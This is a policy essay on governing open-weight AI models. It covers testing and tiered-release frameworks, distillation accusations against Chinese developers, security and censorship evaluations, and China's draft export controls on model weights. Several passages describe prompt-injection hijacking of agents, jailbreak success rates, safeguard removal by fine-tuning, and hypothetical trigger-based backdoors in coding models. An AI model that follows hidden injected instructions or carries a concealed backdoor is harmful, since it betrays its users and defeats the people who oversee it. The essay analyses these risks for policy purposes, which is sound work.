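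In his biological example, Amodei says only that sufficiently capable models "may be able" to help in this way, but there is some evidence that the possibility is close. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Zhang describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting on which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. The best models came within five points of an estimate of human expert performance. These scores don't show that a novice with a model could make a virus, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

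The example is enough to refute a general claim that access favours defence, because the balance between attack and defence can differ from one field to another. But Amodei expects too much of testing before release if he wants it to settle the matter, because a test of how much a model helps an attacker can't measure how quickly a country could vaccinate its population.

### Which models to test, and how

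Tiered release means deciding how widely to share a model according to how much risk its tests reveal. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposed it as an alternative to choosing between fully open and fully closed release. They point out that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others, so one rule for all open-weight models makes little sense. Their proposal concerns advanced general-purpose models but sets no numerical cut-off.

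Tse and colleagues propose a more specific framework for open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in skills relevant to serious harm. A model that exceeds the best closed models should face the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below that level needs only a simplified check.

Under this definition, if closed models keep improving, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could one day count as far below the frontier, even if the networks it could attack were no better defended. Tse and colleagues also use "red lines" for outcomes they consider unacceptable, and these do not move with the frontier. A simplified check might not reveal that a model had crossed one.

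Under the framework, the developer of a model within its scope should attack the model itself by fine-tuning it on harmful material and editing its weights, then measure the most that a well-resourced attacker could get it to do. Tse and colleagues also want a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a closed model with the same abilities, because once a skilled team has removed the safeguards and republished the model, people with no expertise can download the modified version.

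They also ask the developer to consider how well society could absorb the harm, for example whether companies that make DNA to order check what customers order. They call for an overall judgement and offer no formula for combining these considerations. That judgement would be very hard to make, because published weights reach every country at once, including those with no such checks.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes how the company trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyber tasks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Four outside organisations also examined the model, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous skills, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight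 models already posed.

That comparison is reasonable for a model that trails the leaders, but it would be a poor general standard. Every release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of developers could each add a little danger and still pass. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can compound this way, and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

### Who decides, and what follows a failed test

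Özcan and colleagues want government institutes such as AISI to lead in setting the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They would prefer a formal international standard but consider that process too slow. Tse and colleagues leave the decision to the developer, supported by internal committees and, for the most capable models, outside auditors. Amodei's tests would be mandatory, which implies that a government enforces them, but he doesn't say who would run them or what result would block a release.

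Özcan and colleagues object that one company can hold back a model as unsafe while another publishes a similar one after minimal checks. This is a good argument for taking the decision to release weights away from developers. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might give significant help with weapons of mass destruction. That May, DeepSeek published an update of R1 that outperformed Opus 4 on a general index of capability. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, the index did not specifically test the ability to help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous.

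Tse and colleagues sort the results into three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows reports of problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted people or approved uses, or offers a hosted service while evaluation continues |
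| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends release and evaluates the model again |

Z.ai used a staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing risks from skills that are useful for both attack and defence. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before the company offered wider access through its own service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If a developer discovers after publishing the weights that a model belongs in the red zone, the only measures left in the framework are those that others, such as hosting platforms, can take.

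For models that are too risky to publish but valuable to science, Özcan and colleagues suggest giving downloads only to verified researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. They also propose sandboxes, where researchers can experiment without receiving the weights. The sandbox is safer, since a leak from one verified researcher would make the weights openly available.

Thinking Machines describes another intermediate stage, in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. The provider can monitor their use and cut them off. The company, which sells such a service called Tinker, says this provides most of the benefits of openness. That may be true for a startup that wants a customised model, but it isn't for a hospital or a government that needs to hold the weights itself.

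### Cost, uncertain results and foreign developers

Opponents of mandatory testing worry that only large companies could afford it. A single fine-tuning attack may be cheap, but a thorough evaluation needs many, because the result depends on the training data, the number of steps and other settings. Casper and colleagues say that trying every combination would cost too much, and that researchers do not yet know which ones are safe to skip. Large closed developers already have testing teams, while an open developer may earn much less from a model and still have to pay for the same work.

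Supporters answer that small developers would be exempt. Amodei welcomes proposals to fully exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The European Union already requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and its law obliges regulators to keep such burdens proportionate to their purpose. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that evaluations should yield meaningful information about risk without burdening providers excessively.

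An exemption would protect a startup that trains its own small model, but it might not protect one that downloads Kimi K3 and trains it further, because the result could still be near the frontier. Under the EU's code of practice, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider once the changes significantly alter the model's capabilities or systemic risk. Such a rule should not affect a company that trains the model to sort invoices, but one that builds a security tool might have to pay for new tests.

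A more serious objection is that a threshold could amount to a ban. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though it could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. A closed developer can defend such a decision because it can still filter and log the model's use, but an open developer with the same inconclusive result has much weaker grounds for release.

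When test results are unclear, whether a model can be released depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would allow publication only with credible evidence that the developer can effectively mitigate the risks, a standard that few open models at the frontier may ever meet. They accept that this may leave most of the world without access to some models, and regard it as responsible governance. If the government had to prove danger instead, as the Little Tech Association prefers, most models would be released, probably including some that shouldn't be.

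The ban could be temporary. Thinking Machines expects that a model too risky to publish today may become safe enough later, as defenders patch their systems. A developer can also try to remove the danger by filtering harmful documents out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering method added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. But a developer that discovers the problem in its final tests may have to retrain the model from scratch.

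The best argument for a strict rule is that a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once they are published, but can still publish a model it was wrong to withhold. This justifies delaying a model with worrying test results by a few months. It is a weaker argument for a two-year delay, after which the model would be of little use to the people who wanted it.

Testing also does little if foreign developers ignore it, since one published model can make a dangerous ability available to everyone. If American companies held back models that failed and Chinese companies published theirs untested, the danger would arrive a few months later anyway, and American open models would lose users in the meantime. Anthropic concedes that effective testing would have to be global, with even the Chinese Communist Party agreeing to it. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons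 may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing them.

Z.ai's conduct offers some support for this hope, since the company helped write the strictest framework described here and delayed releasing the weights of its own model. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. Agreement would also be harder to reach on cyber skills than on pandemics, because states use cyber skills against one another. Without an agreement, a government can still test a foreign model once its weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. That is too late to prevent the release, but the government can use the results to warn the owners of vulnerable networks about what attackers can now download.

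## The case against relying on Chinese open-weight models

Some American officials and legislators object to American companies building on Kimi or Qwen because the models come from China, regardless of what tests of them show. They argue that Chinese developers copied American work, that American firms will come to depend on the models, that the models may contain hidden faults or censorship, and that their spread serves the Chinese government's interests. The evidence for these claims varies a lot in quality.

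### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which does not offer Claude commercially in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. In June it told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

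| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and reasoning in long tasks |

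Anthropic says the developers bought access from resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the pattern when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

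Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to particular companies by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and other details of the requests. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the logs that would let an outsider check these claims. It also competes with the accused companies, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

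Other American companies have reported similar activity. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. All these companies are unlikely to have mistaken ordinary customers for competitors, so some large-scale distillation very probably took place.

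The US government has made broader accusations with less published evidence. In a memo on 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reports. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he wrote that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* notes that he did not explain how the government knew this. Also in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual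 property through distillation.

Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. The Chinese government replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said that the American threats "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson did not address Anthropic's account of how the campaigns worked. Distillation does go in both directions, as Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 shows. But Moonshot publishes its weights, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese developers broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

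### How much distillation could explain

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Even if Kratsios is right that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, that can explain only a limited part of K3's quality. Anthropic released Fable in June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect the answers and train on them. The Chinese ministry also points to this short interval. It may be long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but Moonshot had probably done most of K3's training before Fable came out. K3 could still depend more heavily on older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot was already distilling before February.

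The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how good a model is. Anthropic attributed about 80% of the exchanges it reported in February to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek. It did not accuse Z.ai in that report, yet CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release four months later. Z.ai may have distilled models without being detected, and a few well-chosen exchanges can improve a model more than many ordinary ones. Still, if distillation explained most of the models' quality, we would expect companies that extracted more to tend to have better models.

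Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that distillation alone is unlikely to explain K3's performance, because the gap between K3 and the best American models is so narrow. He thinks Chinese developers also have a lot of talent and resources. Kratsios's own claims partly support this. He said that Moonshot had used advanced GB300 servers, which would explain some of K3's quality without any copying. He also conceded in his April memo that distilled models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

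Distillation probably saved some Chinese developers months of work on particular skills, especially coding and the use of tools. No published evidence allows a more exact estimate, but defences that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 may make one possible. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that these defences reduce the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders can extract by 90 to 99%. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, their models should fall further behind. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios predicted something similar in April. The test will be imperfect, though, because Anthropic expects distillers to move to American providers with weaker defences.

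Even if the accusations are true, they don't show that a model works badly or endangers the company using it. The main practical risk for the company is legal, since the government might sanction the developer. People also disagree over what counts as theft. CyberScoop points out that American developers trained their own models largely on other people's work from the internet, and critics say they did so almost entirely without consent or payment.

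### Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, worry mainly about dependence on Chinese models. On 29 April 2026 they announced a joint investigation into the growing use of these models. They first wrote to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, and to Anysphere, whose coding model, Composer 2, is based on Kimi. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the chairmen asked which Chinese systems the companies used, why they chose them and what contact they had with the developers. Garbarino warned of "long-term dependence on adversary-controlled technology", according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*.

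In July the chairmen also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, whose co-founder Andy Fang had said that it gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. In the letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they accept that companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise. DoorDash said it looked forward to discussing its use of AI, including American models, with the committees, according to Quartz (2026). In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen called their talks with Airbnb and Anysphere productive.

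The Chinese models' low prices make them attractive. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable, compared with $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

But a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per finished task. In 2025 CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar results. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that this comparison included retries and tool use. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of whether American or Chinese models are cheaper today. DoorDash's own research lab reported that Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5 both performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before. If so, DoorDash had at least one good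 American alternative to Kimi K2.6.

### Can a company depend on a model it has already downloaded?

Opponents of restrictions reply that downloaded weights keep working. If Moonshot went bankrupt or the Chinese government forbade further releases, a company could continue to run its copy of Kimi K2.6. This is a good answer to the fear that Beijing could cut off American businesses' access to the models overnight, at least for those that hold the weights or use an American host. A company that sends its requests to a developer's servers in China could still lose access.

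The counterargument is that models become outdated. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model. It scored 56.2% on the software test SWE-Bench Verified, while GLM-5.2, released seven months later, scored 75.3%. CAISI may have changed its setup between the two evaluations, so the exact difference is uncertain, but a company that had kept the older model would clearly have fallen behind. DoorDash was using Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 less than three months after its release, and Moonshot announced K3 that same month.

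This amounts to dependence only if changing suppliers is hard. A company that uses an unmodified model through a host can often switch after rewriting some instructions and repeating its tests. Anysphere would have more work, because it would have to repeat much of Composer 2's training on a different base model. Keeping an old model is also less of a problem for sorting customer complaints than for writing software, where competitors will quickly adopt a better one.

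The danger is greater for the economy as a whole. Chan compares Chinese AI models to Chinese cars and consumer electronics, which took market share in industries American companies had once dominated. If cheap Chinese models took so many customers that American developers could no longer afford to build new models, there might be nobody to switch to. That has not happened, and Meta, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI all offer American open-weight models. But Chinese models were the three most used on OpenRouter in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Long-term dependence is therefore a reasonable worry for the market's future, but a much weaker reason for one company to stop using a model it can replace.

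### Security weaknesses

CAISI published the first large American evaluation of these problems in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4).

Some of the tests covered the hijacking of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks such as reading and sending email. An attacker can hide an instruction in a message, and a badly trained agent may follow it instead of its user's request. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. In one set of tests, V3.1 produced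 phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model complies when it should refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation shows serious faults in those DeepSeek models, but it can't establish that the faults arose because the models were developed in China.

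CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2 make that explanation less likely. The evaluators tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks across four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the closed American ones. The weakness seems to come from how a particular developer trains its models, so a buyer would learn more from testing each model than from checking its country of origin.

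GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. These results mainly concern misuse by other people, who can remove the refusals anyway. They matter less to a company that wants to sort its own documents.

### Censorship

There is good evidence of censorship, but how much occurs depends heavily on the language. CAISI asked the DeepSeek models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, iHLS reports. Overall, they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates for V3.1 were fairly low. TechRepublic puts them at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

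CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the model's scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. On average, it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The scores were very low in Spanish and Arabic. A programming tool used in English would probably rarely have this problem. A service that summarises Chinese news or answers schoolchildren's questions in Chinese would have much more reason to avoid the model, or at least to check its answers carefully.

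Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Such training would be one way the censorship gets into the weights, and downloading the model would not remove it.

### What running the model yourself protects against

Some criticisms of Chinese models apply only to Chinese online services. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on China, alleged that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. A company that runs the weights on its own servers avoids this problem, because the weights are a file of numbers that cannot open a connection, and the company controls the software around them and can block outside traffic. An American host can offer similar protection from the Chinese developer.

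Running the model locally does much less to prevent hijacking. If a company lets an agent read incoming email and send messages, an outsider can still try to make it leak secrets. The company needs to limit what the agent can open, which tools it can use and what it can do without a person's approval. An American model would need the same limits, but mistakes in setting them are more dangerous with a model that falls for more attacks.

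The most worrying possibility is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that a developer deliberately trains into a model to appear only after a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write secure software for most customers but insert a flaw when it recognises a defence contractor's files. CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2 would probably miss such a backdoor, because evaluators don't know the trigger. UK AISI and CAISI published no results on hijacking or censorship for Kimi K3.

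None of these evaluations provides evidence that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor, but they can't rule one out. A company can reasonably accept that uncertainty when it uses a model to sort restaurant reviews, where a hidden fault could do little damage. Accepting it would be much harder to justify when the model writes software that controls a power station, even if people review every line.

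### Does their spread serve Beijing?

*Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, calls advanced Chinese systems a serious and growing threat. It counts at least seven developers with formidable models and says that these developers set prices to undercut American competitors. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers can give the country's military and intelligence services the capabilities they distil. But the Chinese military would not lose any capability if DoorDash stopped using Kimi, a Chinese model.

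American use could help Beijing in more direct ways. Companies that use a Chinese developer's own service pay the developer and may also give it data. Downloading the weights for free and running them in the United States avoids both, but may still improve the model's reputation and encourage programmers to build tools for it. Censored answers could also influence users, though CAISI's results suggest this effect would be small in English.

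Adoption of Chinese models is also less uniform than the warnings imply. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. But in its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded less than 5% as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss was in its own first month. American developers can evidently attract users when they publish a good model.

The clearest benefit to Beijing so far is political. In its reply to the distillation accusations, the Chinese Commerce Ministry cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked their government not to cut off Chinese models. The startups were defending their own interests, and may have been right to, but they also gave Beijing an argument against sanctions. According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because new restrictions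 could anger industry or Beijing. The government might also have to disclose its own use. In September, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

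## China's case for open release under state control

Open release benefits Beijing politically, but Chinese developers have their own commercial reasons for giving away models that were very expensive to train. The government has supported these developers, but it is also building the legal means to stop them from releasing their models.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A Beijing startup that sells access to a closed model has to persuade foreign customers to send their data to a Chinese company they may barely know. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model themselves. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, says this openness has won Chinese developers trust, brand recognition and users around the world, at the cost of revenue. The developers also want outsiders to build on their models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export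 curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The developers can then learn from what outsiders build and the faults they find.

Publishing weights also helps companies that are short of chips. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that American export controls make it hard for Chinese developers to serve many users while training their next models. When the weights are public, foreign hosts can serve users that the developer can't, as happened after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed other startups how an open release could help them attract investors and staff.

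These reasons may not last. By April 2026 Alibaba had kept its best model closed for the first time. In *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published in his newsletter Transpacifica, Webster interprets this as company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing open models. Alibaba already has a large cloud business and many users, so it probably gains less from publicity than a startup does. A startup that becomes famous might also close its best model.

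The government's reasons are partly diplomatic. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese models may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies. Cheap, capable models also threaten the high prices that American developers charge, which may appeal to a government whose companies can't buy the best American chips. Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks unacceptable. That seems right, but we can infer little from the releases about how carefully officials had assessed those risks.

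Webster doubts that the Communist Party will turn against open weights once dissidents can use them, though some observers expect it to. The best models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars, and anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience still has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what people write. He considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible reason for the party to change course.

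### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some people took this as a commitment to publish weights whatever the risk.

Webster points out that Xi offered four views on international AI development in the speech, and only the first concerned openness and common benefit. The second was a call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment's Matt Sheehan notes that "control" here means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue.

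Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI gives them equal emphasis. The government used the phrase "open source and openness" in a 2017 AI plan, before today's language models existed, to mean sharing technical advances in general. Webster concludes that Beijing had embraced open models without deciding how to balance them against control. Three months later, the government proposed export controls on some weights, which supports that interpretation.

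China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it first proposed in 2025. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry, answering reporters' questions, promised extra support for technology exports that the organisation's members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together (reprinted in ITHome, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Export controls would make membership more attractive, because this support is only worth having if non-members face more obstacles.

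### From private meetings to Announcement 48

Officials were already discussing limits before Xi spoke. On 8 July Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that the Commerce Ministry had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of the people said the participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones, and that these limits might apply only to future releases. One said officials had also discussed restricting who could fund AI startups and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

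Neither the ministry nor the three companies commented, but a later account from Chinese state media fits the report. An etnet article, *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), summarises a post from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the post, officials began work on the revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers quoted there said the published text reflected several of the companies' concerns.

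In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed stricter rules. Developers of basic open-source tools would have to file a simple notice, and developers of more advanced tools would have to undergo a security review. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models would have to keep them unpublished or inside China.

The government made its own proposal on 16 October, when the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

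*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, lists the proposed bans, which cover models trained on China's "core data", high-performance agents for settings such as defence, and AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Technology for finding software flaws with AI and the core technology of the most advanced large models would need a licence. The ministries count the weights as core technology, along with things that open-weight developers usually keep private, such as key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and methods for making training more efficient.

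### The three tests

A large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, global usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

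Accounts differ on how these conditions combine. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times combines the size test with a requirement that the developer trained the model on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat such data as a separate ground for control, and ChinaTalk also reads the three tests as alternatives. Their reading is more likely to be right because both analyse the draft in detail. Under it, even a small model could need a licence if, for example, its developer had trained it on sensitive power-grid records. The draft exempts a model from the data rule if the important data is legally public, or if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions.

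No released Chinese model was thought to have met the computation test by 20 October. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The United States had used the same threshold in a rule on exporting model weights, but withdrew the rule in May 2025.

The size test matters more because many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, but its name indicates that only about 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

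C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. With N at 95 billion, Alibaba would have to train the model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A test based only on computation would therefore miss some very large models.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the size test. But the ministry proposes to exempt technology that is already public, so Moonshot would not need a licence for the weights it has published. It could still need one to give a foreign partner K3's training code or unpublished checkpoints. The exemption would not cover a new model of the same size until Moonshot published it.

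It is harder to tell whether the draft's controls would cover DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of DeepSeek's models exceeds 2 trillion parameters, so V4-Pro meets neither numerical test, and its coverage depends on the rankings. It did comparatively badly in AISI's simulated network attacks, but it might enter a top ten for usage or training efficiency. The draft doesn't name an official ranking, and different organisations often rank the same models differently. Rankings also change quickly, so the controls could start or stop applying to a model without any change to its weights.

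ChinaTalk notes that developers could avoid the size test by keeping their models just under 2 trillion parameters, but that would hold back a company that wants the best possible model. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek and Z.ai already have models near or above 1 trillion. If Chinese models keep growing at this rate, most of the best new ones will soon be above the threshold.

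### Selling access and exporting weights

The Commerce Ministry looks at whether restricted technology leaves China. It doesn't leave when a foreign customer only uses a model through an app. The table applies the ministry's explanation to a model whose core technology would need a licence.

| What the Chinese company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or an API (a paid connection for software) | No export licence |
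| Offers a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | No export licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | No export licence |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

With an automatic licence, a company could usually export as soon as it had reported the export. The ordinary procedure is much slower. According to Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a legal guide from July 2025, the company applies to provincial officials before signing a contract, the officials arrange a technical review, and the company applies again after signing. The guide adds that companies rarely use this process and that officials publish no record of their decisions.

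As the ministry has described it, the system makes open release easier than a private sale to a single customer. If a German bank wanted to run a future Kimi model on its own servers, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to give the weights to the bank alone. It could get an automatic licence by publishing the weights for everyone, and the bank could then download them.

That could change. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details of the simplified procedures. It might attach conditions to automatic licences or exclude some models. OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다* also stresses that a new open release would still count as an export. Developers could publish a model quickly, but they would have to tell the government first.

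### Registration, and what DeepSeek and MiniMax received

The catalogue is still a draft, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since 16 October. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and covers exports that had already begun. A company must register before it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that exporters must state the recipient, destination, purpose and estimated value of the export on the form.

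Those questions suit a contract with a named buyer much better than a file that anyone can download. But the form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and suggests Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license.

The rule on foreign control seems to be a response to the case of Manus, an AI agent startup that moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and in April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion deal. Under the proposed rules, the government could require an export licence for such a sale even after the company had left China.

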